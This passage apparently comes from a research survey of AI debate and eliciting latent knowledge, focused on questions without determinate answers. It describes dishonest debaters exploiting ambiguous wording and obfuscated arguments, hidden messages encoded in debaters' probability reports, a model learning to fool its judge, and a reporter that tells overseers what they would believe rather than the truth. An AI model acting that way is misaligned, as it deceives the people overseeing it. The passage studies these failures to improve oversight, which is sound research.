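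The remedy creates what Irving and colleagues call a balance issue, since debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Training makes the balance delicate. If judges accept a plea of ignorance over the best substantive answer 55% of the time, an agent trained to win will plead ignorance every time, so slightly lenient judges could eliminate all the useful answers. If the judges were slightly stricter, agents would never plead ignorance, even about Alaska and Bali.

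Developers would notice if agents constantly pleaded ignorance, because the debates would be visibly useless. They would not notice if agents gave confident answers to questions that have no determinate answer, because the results would look like success. Developers could test the judges on a mixture of determinate questions and clear dilemmas, but they would first have to decide which questions belong in each group.

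Deciding whether to accept a plea that a question has no answer is hardest when the question is contested. An agent debating whether it is wrong to eat meat can always point out that informed people disagree. If that is enough for the plea to succeed, debate will never give a moral answer that anyone seriously disputes. A moral realist would also object that disagreement does not show that there is no answer. If it is not enough, the agents will probably argue for whichever view the judge finds more convincing. Irving and colleagues doubt whether success on simple factual questions would carry over to complex moral ones. They ask whether debate can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", which assumes that some sentiments are wrong. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in a debate. If that opinion still changes sides with each new statement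 at the end, the debate has not settled the question.

### Ambiguous words in OpenAI's trials

Human trials showed a different weakness. *Writeup* (2020) describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI agents. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early free-form debates fell short even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points.

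The researchers then made debaters focus on one narrow claim at a time, and dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguous wording. In one problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
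|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |
| Only the ice | Yes | Not necessarily |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. But the dishonest debater could switch to the second meaning when the honest one attacked the claim about displacement, and back to the first when the honest one attacked the conclusion. This trick was hard to explain within the 250-character limit. Judges couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also used ambiguous phrases.

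The researchers responded by adding cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which does not know which part of its argument the debater later attacked. If the copies consistently say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class at least as large. The researchers also found it promising in several practical examples. Human debaters cannot copy themselves, so they had to approximate the rule, for example by going back and replaying the debate after an answer changed.

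Cross-examination suits ambiguous and underspecified questions because it makes a debater supply the missing meaning, but it could penalise honest answers to vague questions. Suppose an honest agent must answer yes or no when asked whether a half-replaced chair is still the same chair, and each copy of the agent says yes 60% of the time. Barnes and colleagues suggest allowing about ten repetitions of a question. The chance that ten independent copies all agree is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so an opponent could almost always find a contradiction. A commenter on the writeup raised a similar worry about a variant of the rule, noting that honest partners might give different answers if the question is abstruse enough.

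The agent could consistently reply that the case is borderline. But Barnes and colleagues propose that if a dishonest debater says neither meaning is right, the opponent should rephrase the question and show the judge that the debater is being evasive. The judge would need some way to tell an evasive "neither" from an accurate one. Judges in these trials were also told that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims. That made sense for physics problems, but on the chair question it would lead the judge to look for a lie that might not exist.

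The trials could not test any of this, because the researchers wanted questions with "clearly one right answer". But while preparing a dishonest case, they sometimes noticed that the question was underspecified and that another answer was quite reasonable. This suggests a modest use for debate, since asking someone to argue for the "wrong" answer can expose a missing detail before anyone trains on the question.

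Another commenter proposed allowing a tie for questions such as "Are viruses alive?", which people have largely stopped arguing about now that they understand the complications. The commenter saw that a tie would not be enough for questions of value. Someone who has to choose between two actions must still pick one, even if "right" is too vague to settle which.

### Judges as a source of random answers

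Later theory does not require judges to agree. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent human judgment as a random source that answers each question "yes" with some fixed probability. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

In one example, an agent reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If the other agent objects, human raters judge the study, and the first agent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. Disagreement among raters then causes no difficulty, because the agents are debating how many raters would see a flaw, which has a determinate answer. In Coyne's terms, the raters provide evidence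 about a community's views, but they don't establish whether the study is flawed.

The theorem still requires a clear-cut final answer. The whole procedure must return "yes" more than two thirds of the time when the answer is yes, and less than one third of the time when it is no. If a long, careful procedure would return "yes" to "Is eating meat wrong?" 40% of the time, the theorem does not apply, although a debate could still establish that the figure is about 40%.

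The result must also not be too sensitive to the raters. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if raters approve all 20 of its steps. If each step has a 99% chance of approval, the plan passes 82% of the time. At 97%, it passes only 54% of the time, so a two-point change at each step changes the plan's chance of passing by about 27 points. The amount of human judgment the method needs grows with the square of this sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the source is wrong about some questions. A moral realist would see this as the main difficulty with the meat question, since any number of raters could share the same mistake.

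### When the protocol returns no answer

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a dishonest strategy that also appeared in human debates. An agent can break an easy question into hard parts so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. For example, quick tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest agent can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains none. The opponent knows that one assertion is false but not which.

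In the new game, a prover breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a human judges the last one. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can spread its doubt across the subclaims, and the prover will struggle to show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable.

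The result depends on a stability condition. A July 2026 revision corrected this condition after the researchers found an error in their main theorem. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. One example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. The table extends the example to narrower majorities. Its last column gives the theorem's minimum reward for an honest prover, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim, which is two here.

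| Studies in favour | Favourable studies that must be wrong to lose the majority | ρ | Honest prover's minimum expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1 in 4 | 4 | 1/64 |
| 60% | 1 in 6 | 6 | 1/216 |
| 52% | 1 in 26 | 26 | 1/17,576 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the condition is natural for "fuzzy human judgments", because people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. In the housing paper, for example, the recommendation changes when affordability receives more than 57% of the weight, so a councillor who would give it somewhere between 50% and 65% has no stable argument for either policy. A prover who relies on an unstable argument loses on average, even if the conclusion is true. This version of debate comes closer than any other to withholding an answer when the judge's views are too imprecise to support one.

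But instability and indeterminacy are different. A correct but delicate argument is unstable, so when the debate gives no answer, the agents may only have failed to find a sturdier argument. Conversely, if nearly all judges firmly believe that eating meat is acceptable, an argument from that belief may be stable even though informed people elsewhere reject it. The theorem also assumes that every question has either a proof of "yes" or a proof of "no" that someone could check with the help of human judgment, so it guarantees nothing when neither proof exists.

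### Good human input

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how a developer might use this theory. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. One of their main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Random errors should cancel out during training, so the researchers worry mainly about systematic ones.

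They restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgments. This makes the assumption easier to defend, because "correct" has a clearer meaning. They still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that some earlier successes in scalable oversight probably depended on evaluators knowing things that the models did not, which is a further reason for caution.

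Even when value judgments are excluded, questions can still contain vague words. Buhl and colleagues warn that an agent could repeat the iceberg trick by defining a term differently in different subclaims, so that an invalid argument looks valid to judges who see only the final pieces. Cross-examination guards against this but prover-estimator debate does not, and they hope someone will combine the two. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that debate may fail on tasks without clear criteria because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

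These methods remain largely untested on people. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, notes that more recent human experiments have not used cross-examination and that nobody has tested prover-estimator debate empirically. The agenda also assumes that the outputs people judge have a "ground truth quality" that is knowable in theory, so its proposed experiments would mostly leave out indeterminate questions.

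### True evidence and its framing

Even when a question has a determinate answer, an agent arguing for that answer has some choice over which evidence to present. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine an agent that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can choose evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The verdict is correct and every statement may be true, but the agent has also influenced what the judge believes about the owners.

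They prove a related result for doubly-efficient debate, where an agent reports a probability at every step. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so the agent can raise each report slightly to signal one hidden message, or lower it to signal another. If the shift is small enough, the agent's chance of winning hardly changes. The information about the message in the transcript grows roughly with the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until it reveals the whole message. An agent that halves the shift to avoid detection therefore needs about four times as many rounds.

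The proposed partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds, since random errors tend to cancel while a constant shift does not. Averaging over 100 rounds can expose a shift a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single round, but it gives the judge more work. The theorem measures how much information a transcript contains but does not show that people would notice it or change their minds, so the bridge example remains an illustration.

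On questions of value, framing can change the verdict. The bridge is unsafe however the agent describes it, and an opponent can correct a misleading description. But suppose two agents debate whether it is wrong to eat meat. One describes a pig's last hours, and the other describes a family's traditional meals and a farmer's livelihood. Every statement is true, so neither agent has an error to expose. A judge who has not decided how much each consideration matters may decide while listening, and may give more weight to whatever came last or was most vivid.

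The existing safeguards are weaker here. Irving and colleagues would have judges punish misleading statements, but judges can only call a framing misleading if they have some idea of a fair one, and people with different values may disagree about that too. Holland and colleagues' remedy compares each report with a correct probability, but there may be no correct emphasis to compare a framing with. Buhl and colleagues accept that debate might miss true but subtly misleading claims even in AI research, and mention *Unexploitable search* as a possible response. Choosing at random among equally good answers, as that paper proposes, might stop an agent from always favouring one side, but each judge would still hear an argument framed in a particular way.

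A developer could at least find out how much the framing matters. AISI's agenda calls for experiments on how small changes in the input affect debates with human judges. For the meat question, one simple change would be to show a second group of judges the same true statements in a different order. If the two groups reached different verdicts, the developer would have good reason not to train on either verdict.

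## Debate experiments: mostly questions with a known answer

Researchers have tested debate mainly on questions with a known answer, because they need that answer to measure how often debate leads judges to it. They also need to know which debater defended the false answer to test the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The questions mainly cover reading comprehension, mathematics, code and scientific facts, usually with one right answer and one wrong one. Without a known answer, researchers can still show two groups of judges the same arguments in a different order, which can reveal that a verdict is unreliable but not which verdict is better. Tests with known answers cannot show what judges do when both answers are defensible or neither is correct.

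In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge rated each solution unaided. In the debate version, the Gemini model also acted as a critic, which attacked the solution and received whatever reward the solver lost. Without the critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the solver was learning to fool the judge. This fall was detectable because the problems had an answer key. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. The peak was 72.6% without the critic, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key.

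The researchers kept the answer key out of the debate training and used it only to measure the results. Kenton and colleagues list "subjective value judgments" among the tasks that most need debate, but on those tasks nobody could tell whether ratings rose because the answers improved or because the judge was more thoroughly deceived. They also found that, without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. This was clearly a fault on mathematics problems, but a critic that defeated every answer to the meat question might be exploiting the judge, or might be right that every answer is open to serious objection.

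### Claims that are disputed but checkable

Some questions cause fierce public arguments even though researchers can check the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. A typical claim is that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. The researchers recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones.

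Judges marked each claim true or false and gave their confidence, spent three rounds reading arguments from GPT-4o and asking it questions, and then answered again. In 448 sessions, two AI advisers argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Debate's final lead |
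|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy in both groups by about seven points. Its lead over a single adviser was larger among mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate and made sceptical judges more accurate. When a wrong adviser contradicted mainstream judges who had started with the right answer, only 39.5% of their final answers were still right, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. Neither the lead among sceptical judges nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that prior beliefs change how much debate helps. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports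 leads of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10, so the lower figure presumably comes from climate.

It is easy to outperform an adviser that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic model, which was right on 75% of the questions. They told the 192 participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The researchers were studying confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In their second study, people grew more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

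The COVID-19 claims are controversial, but differences in values are not why informed people disagree about them. Two people who disagree about how well cloth masks work can look at the same filtration measurements. If they disagree about whether schools should require masks, they also have to weigh illness against discomfort and disrupted lessons, which a fact-checker's answer key does not cover.

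### Human judges compared with weaker models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, looked for subjects on which people would have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Across their experiments, 507 people each judged one case argued by copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, so the researchers could count both the people a debate corrected and those it misled.

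Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The first figure probably overstates the benefit of debate, because judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had forgotten their first answers and guessed again, they would have gained almost nine points. Debate's final lead of about nine points over the single adviser is a fairer measure. Combining several judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

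Model judges had mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that debate helps more when it gives judges information they lack than when they have to revise a belief. If so, debate may do little for someone who already knows how farms treat animals and is deciding how much that matters.

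Carro and colleagues left out subjective topics, including the politically polarised ones on which people hold their strongest beliefs, because these often lack an objective answer against which to score the judges. They argue that a debate on such a topic might change people's minds without improving their judgment, and their verdicts would then be no better for training a model to be honest. They think these questions need other measures, such as bias and fairness, and plan a separate study.

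Their design would also have suited some of these questions badly. They told each debater to keep to its assigned position throughout, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up saying the same thing in different words. That rule makes sense when one statement is true and the other false. But it would forbid two debaters arguing about a half-replaced chair from agreeing that it is a borderline case, even though that would be the most accurate answer available.

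### When both debaters are wrong

Tests in which debaters choose their own answers are closer to the case of a question with no determinate answer, because both debaters can be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako ran such debates on coding and reasoning problems. When neither debater was right, judges still tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. The problems had right answers that the debaters missed, but the judge was in a similar position to someone who must accept "yes" or "no" about the chair when neither is correct.

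A different format produced better reward labels, the verdicts on a model's answers that are used to train it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a critic say whether it agreed. The judge's labels were scored with equal weight on recognising right and wrong answers. For three of five pairs of models, the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points compared with a single adviser, mostly because judges rejected wrong solutions that they would otherwise have approved. For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

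The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of trusting them. Both conditions are hard to apply to a contested question. A judge can work through an input that supposedly makes a program fail, but has no similar way to check the claim that a pig's suffering outweighs a family's traditions. Nobody can show that the critic judges such claims better than the judge does without first assuming which claims are right. Elasky and colleagues say only that their result might extend to tasks that a program cannot check.

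### An experiment on subjective questions

For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 questions with no answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, but the set also included matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Because they could not test whether debaters lost more often when defending false answers, they tested whether debaters lost more often when arguing against their own beliefs. This fits the ordinary idea of a lie, since a liar has to disbelieve what they are saying.

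To find out what a model believed, the researchers asked it each question five times, took the most common answer and then reworded the question. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers. This made the beliefs easier to measure but removed more than half the questions, probably including many of the vague or evenly balanced ones that a model would be expected to answer inconsistently.

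The four models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated one another with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In some debates, a model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched without a description. The real judge had instructions to stay objective.

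All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may already have agreed with those beliefs. The researchers did not measure the judge's beliefs, and some of their questions were dilemmas that most models would probably answer the same way. If the judge shared the common answer, a debater defending it would win more often whether or not the debater believed it. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without choosing a winner, it rated arguments against a model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The two measures therefore favored opposite sides, and the researchers had no answer key to check which one to trust.

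### Substitutes for accuracy

Even without an answer key, researchers can measure whether a verdict changes when the debaters swap speaking order. When the debaters in the 2025 study took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. Experimenters often swap the order and average the results, which is fair to the debaters but hides for which questions the verdict depends on who speaks last.

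Carro and colleagues also measured how often the judge favoured the same side of a question across repeated sessions with different debaters. The table's last column shows the average agreement that coin tosses would produce.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Agreement | Agreement from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debaters take turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
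| Debaters speak at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The verdicts were fairly stable, but a judge who ignored every argument and followed its own opinion would score 100% on stability. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of the agreement, so a stable verdict may show only that the debate had little effect.

Researchers can also check whether different judges come to agree. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss the factual debates they had read. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to move towards the majority whether or not it was right. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

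The make-up of the panel mattered too. On panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion therefore tended to spread errors on the single-model panels and remove them on the mixed ones. The researchers could see this because they had an answer key. If both panels had discussed the meat question, an observer would have seen judges joining the majority on each but could not have told which panel was improving.

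Agreement can be misleading even when judges never talk to one another. Before reading a debate, the human judges in the 2026 study were right 41.3% of the time. If three judges answered independently with that accuracy on every question, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about 74% of the time, because 0.587³ is much larger than 0.413³. At the 57.6% accuracy they reached after the debate, a unanimous verdict would be right about 71% of the time. Researchers can tell these two cases apart only with an answer key. If a question has no right answer, human judges may still agree because they grew up with the same customs, and model judges because they learned from similar data.

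None of these experiments included a later check on whether the judges still endorsed their verdicts. Such a check might expose verdicts that depended on a vivid closing speech. But people can become attached to an answer because they have already given it, and the participants who grew more confident in wrong answers after doing their own research would probably still have endorsed those answers a week later.

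The experiments also did not test whether judges could state the other side's case. A researcher could ask someone who had decided that eating meat is acceptable to set out the argument against it, then ask vegetarians whether the account was fair. This would be a small addition to a study like that of Rahman and colleagues, whose judges already wrote a justification for each final verdict. A judge who failed the test had probably not considered both sides properly. Researchers would not have to assume which verdict was right, because a judge could pass the test and decide either way.

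## Eliciting latent knowledge: asking only unambiguous questions

Debate and recursive reward modelling give a judge more help with whatever question someone asks. Christiano and colleagues, who set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021, instead explicitly restrict the questions a model should answer to those with an unambiguous right answer. This restriction avoids many of the difficulties other proposals have with disagreement, but it works only if people can keep ambiguous questions out, or if wrong answers to them do no harm.

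### Two reporters that pass the same test

"Eliciting latent knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the footage so far from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, such as locking a door, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system evaluates many sequences this way and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

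To predict that video for the right reasons, the predictor must represent the photograph. This is its latent knowledge, information it uses but nobody can see in the video. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a second part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers could train the reporter on simple scenes in which people are sure what happened, but two very different reporters would pass this training.

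- The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human concepts. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers in every simple scene, but when there is a photograph in front of the lens, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Developers cannot just add such scenes to the training data, because the photograph would fool the people labelling them.

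One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that model depends only on the human, while the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, so the penalty favours the simulator if the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues tried several other remedies and found a possible counterexample to each.

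Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method depends only on behaviour and does not favour any of the models that do equally well in training, it may produce a model that simulates the evaluator. The theorem does not show that this will happen, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's inner workings. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then under the assumptions of a second theorem, every model that performs as well as possible is a simulator.

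### Where the restriction appears

Christiano and colleagues call their aim "narrow" elicitation. It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and that would have an unambiguous answer for someone who understood what was happening in the world. It leaves out unclear definitions and concepts the person would have to learn first. Xu explained the idea further in an online discussion held by ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 proposal. He wrote that the state of the world always determines the answer to a narrow question, even if a fake diamond or a tampered sensor means no human could find it out.

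The same restriction appears in the proposal's sketch of a training program, in a note saying that the questions chosen should be ones that "a human thinks can be answered unambiguously". It also applies to criticisms of a training method. A critic has to describe a case in which the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer, even though it knows that answer is wrong. The case could involve a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not someone who replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, because it is unclear whether that is a robbery. If the answers are estimates of a quantity, they must differ by much more than any ambiguity in how people define that quantity.

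Ambiguous questions would also damage the training. Christiano and colleagues point out that when a reporter learns to predict human answers, anything arbitrary in those answers gives the simulator an advantage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training questions are about half-repaired chairs, and the annotator unknowingly calls a chair "the same" whenever it still has its original seat. The simulator can learn this habit and match all 1,000 labels. The translator has no fact to report in those 20 cases, so if it guesses, it matches only about 990. Training would then favour the simulator, which would also call a stolen diamond safe.

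*Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests a more forgiving rule. An answer gets a penalty of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than some alternative answer, and 0 otherwise. For the half-repaired chair, "the same" and "a different chair" both get 0, so the annotator's habit no longer matters. RLHF would instead make the annotator choose one answer and train on that choice. But because both answers get 0 under the more forgiving rule, training doesn't control which one the reporter gives.

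### Ambiguity as a sign of trouble

Christiano and colleagues argue that narrow questions may be enough for safety because, if the world is going well, nobody should need to examine borderline cases to see whether people are safe. Once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. People who stay safe can work out harder questions later, including what they want in the long run. The proposal therefore does not need a direct answer to "Is it wrong to eat meat?", and its supporters treat even "How good are the consequences of this action?" as far outside its scope.

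This argument is more convincing for a whole population than for one person. Hospitals already have patients whose brains have stopped working while machines keep their hearts beating, and families and doctors sometimes disagree about whether such a patient is alive, even though no AI system caused the ambiguity. A planner that treated every such case as a disaster would reject any future that contained one of these patients. But if it became unclear whether most people in a city were alive, it would be reasonable to conclude that something had gone badly wrong.

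### Asking why it looks that way

Christiano and colleagues discuss several borderline cases to clarify what they want. In each, they ask why something looks like an X instead of whether it really is one.

Someone sits on a chair and a minute later asks an AI system whether it is the same chair. The system might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields in which no single object lasts from one minute to the next. It should still say "yes" if nothing unusual happened, because the person uses "it is the same chair" to explain why the chair looks the same. If someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair. But it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it, when the real reason is that someone chose matching parts.

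In a similar case, an AI system builds a strawberry on a plate from scratch, and it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. The reporter only has to say whether someone picked the fruit from a plant or it has some very unusual origin, which it may describe as "something beyond your ken". If it is also unclear what counts as a strawberry plant, the person can ask where the plant came from. An ordinary history eventually leads back to a plant that was growing before the AI system did anything strange.

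In the miasma case, the people asking believe that bad air causes flu, whereas the AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the system to say that miasma was present, because people use the word to explain a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the system should say that miasma was not the cause, even though the pattern looks the same. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here and would not accept a case about miasma as evidence against a training method.

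Asking why something looks the way it does often helps, because it replaces a vague question about what the thing is with a determinate one about what happened to it. It doesn't always remove the vagueness. If a restorer replaces one screw in a chair, "It looks the same because nothing happened to it" is close enough to the truth. After many replacements that explanation is false, but there is no exact number at which it becomes false. The reporter could give the exact number of new parts, but a planner that has to accept or reject the restorer's plan would still need a cut-off, like the one-part limit for the robot repairing an antique chair.

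Miasma is a harder test because the explanation itself relies on a mistaken theory. If the ten guests had all eaten the same spoiled fish, the cause would be neither an infection passing between them nor a poisoner targeting them. The theory of bad air doesn't determine whether "miasma" should cover spoiled fish. The AI system could explain bacteria, but narrow elicitation does not require it to teach people new concepts.

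### Changes to a person's mind

The approach has most difficulty with gradual changes to someone's values. Suppose a woman talks to an AI assistant every evening for a year and comes to believe it is wrong to eat meat. If she asks why she changed her mind, the reporter could list every conversation accurately. Some histories would settle whether the assistant had helped her or manipulated her, for instance if it had lied to her. But if everything it told her was true, two people could agree about the whole history and still disagree about which it had done, so asking why would have led from one contested question to another.

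Physical changes to the brain raise a similar problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines that influence Bob's neurons. Someone asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but a machine worked out the answer. It would be false to say that he answered correctly because he had learned it at school. If someone asks him for a random number and a machine makes him say "7", the reporter may attribute his answer to chance, because people have no better explanation of such choices. Narrow elicitation would therefore miss machines that affect only behaviour that already seems random. Over many years, such small influences might change what a person cares about.

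Christiano and colleagues accept that such manipulation is outside the scope of narrow elicitation and suggest handling it by comparing possible futures. In their example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that will lead a viewer, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips. The viewer cannot tell that anything went wrong. But he could have seen many other advertisements that seemed just as good to him beforehand, and after almost all of them he would still think a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome. An AI system could compare these futures and give little weight to the outlier without identifying the manipulation.

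However, an unusual result is not always bad. The table compares the advertisement with two other cases from discussions of this proposal.

| What varies | Most alternatives | The unusual case |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement someone sees | He thinks paperclips are unimportant | He devotes his life to paperclips |
| The argument a friend makes | She keeps her present values | A good argument changes her values |
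| The mixture of gases people breathe | They slowly lose their reason | Normal air keeps them sane |

Simply preferring the majority of outcomes would protect the man from the advertisement, but it would also exclude the friend's argument and count madness as the normal result of reflection. Christiano and colleagues raise the problem of the air and propose giving extra weight to conditions like those in which humans have historically lived. That seems reasonable for air, which has changed little for a very long time, but it is less helpful with a new moral argument.

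Wei Dai raised the problem of good arguments in the discussion of ARC's proposal. The reply conceded that the method would filter out anything that significantly changed a person's values unless the person specifically wanted it. People can choose which arguments to hear. But if they cannot define the difference between a helpful friend and a manipulative one, this approach will not make an AI system clarify it for them. They could spend time thinking alone or talk only to people they trust.

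### Plans that end up in the ambiguous region

The strongest reason to worry about border cases is that a planner may seek them out. In ARC's discussion, Charlie Steiner argued that human judgments depend on the details of how people model the world. This may not matter in ordinary situations, but it could cause trouble if an AI system's search favors plans that lead to cases where those details decide the answer.

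Suppose 10,000 plans for guarding the vault pass every other check. In one, the system mildly sedates everyone who lives nearby, leaving it unclear whether they still count as healthy. Someone who picked a plan at random would almost never choose this one. But sedating the neighbors makes them less likely to steal the diamond, so the plan might score highest for security. If it did, a planner that searched all 10,000 plans would choose it every time, unless the reporter's answer ruled it out.

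One reply in the discussion was that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" and did not yet need one, because existing training methods failed even in clear cases. That is a good reason to study clear cases first, though it does not show that a method that handled them all would be safe. Another reply accepted any answer that a person could defensibly agree with after learning the facts in some way, and asked critics for a concrete case in which this would be catastrophic. Steiner took this to mean a case in which people would sometimes make a catastrophic judgment, and thought such cases exist.

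The sedated residents could provide one. The forgiving rule penalizes neither "healthy" nor "not healthy", so the reporter may say "healthy", and the planner gets no warning. Treating ambiguity as a sign of trouble protects people only if they are told about the ambiguity. Asking why the residents are so calm would expose the sedation, because that question has a determinate answer. This works less well if the planner finds a route in which every step looks normal, such as a gradual change in the advice local doctors give about sleeping pills.

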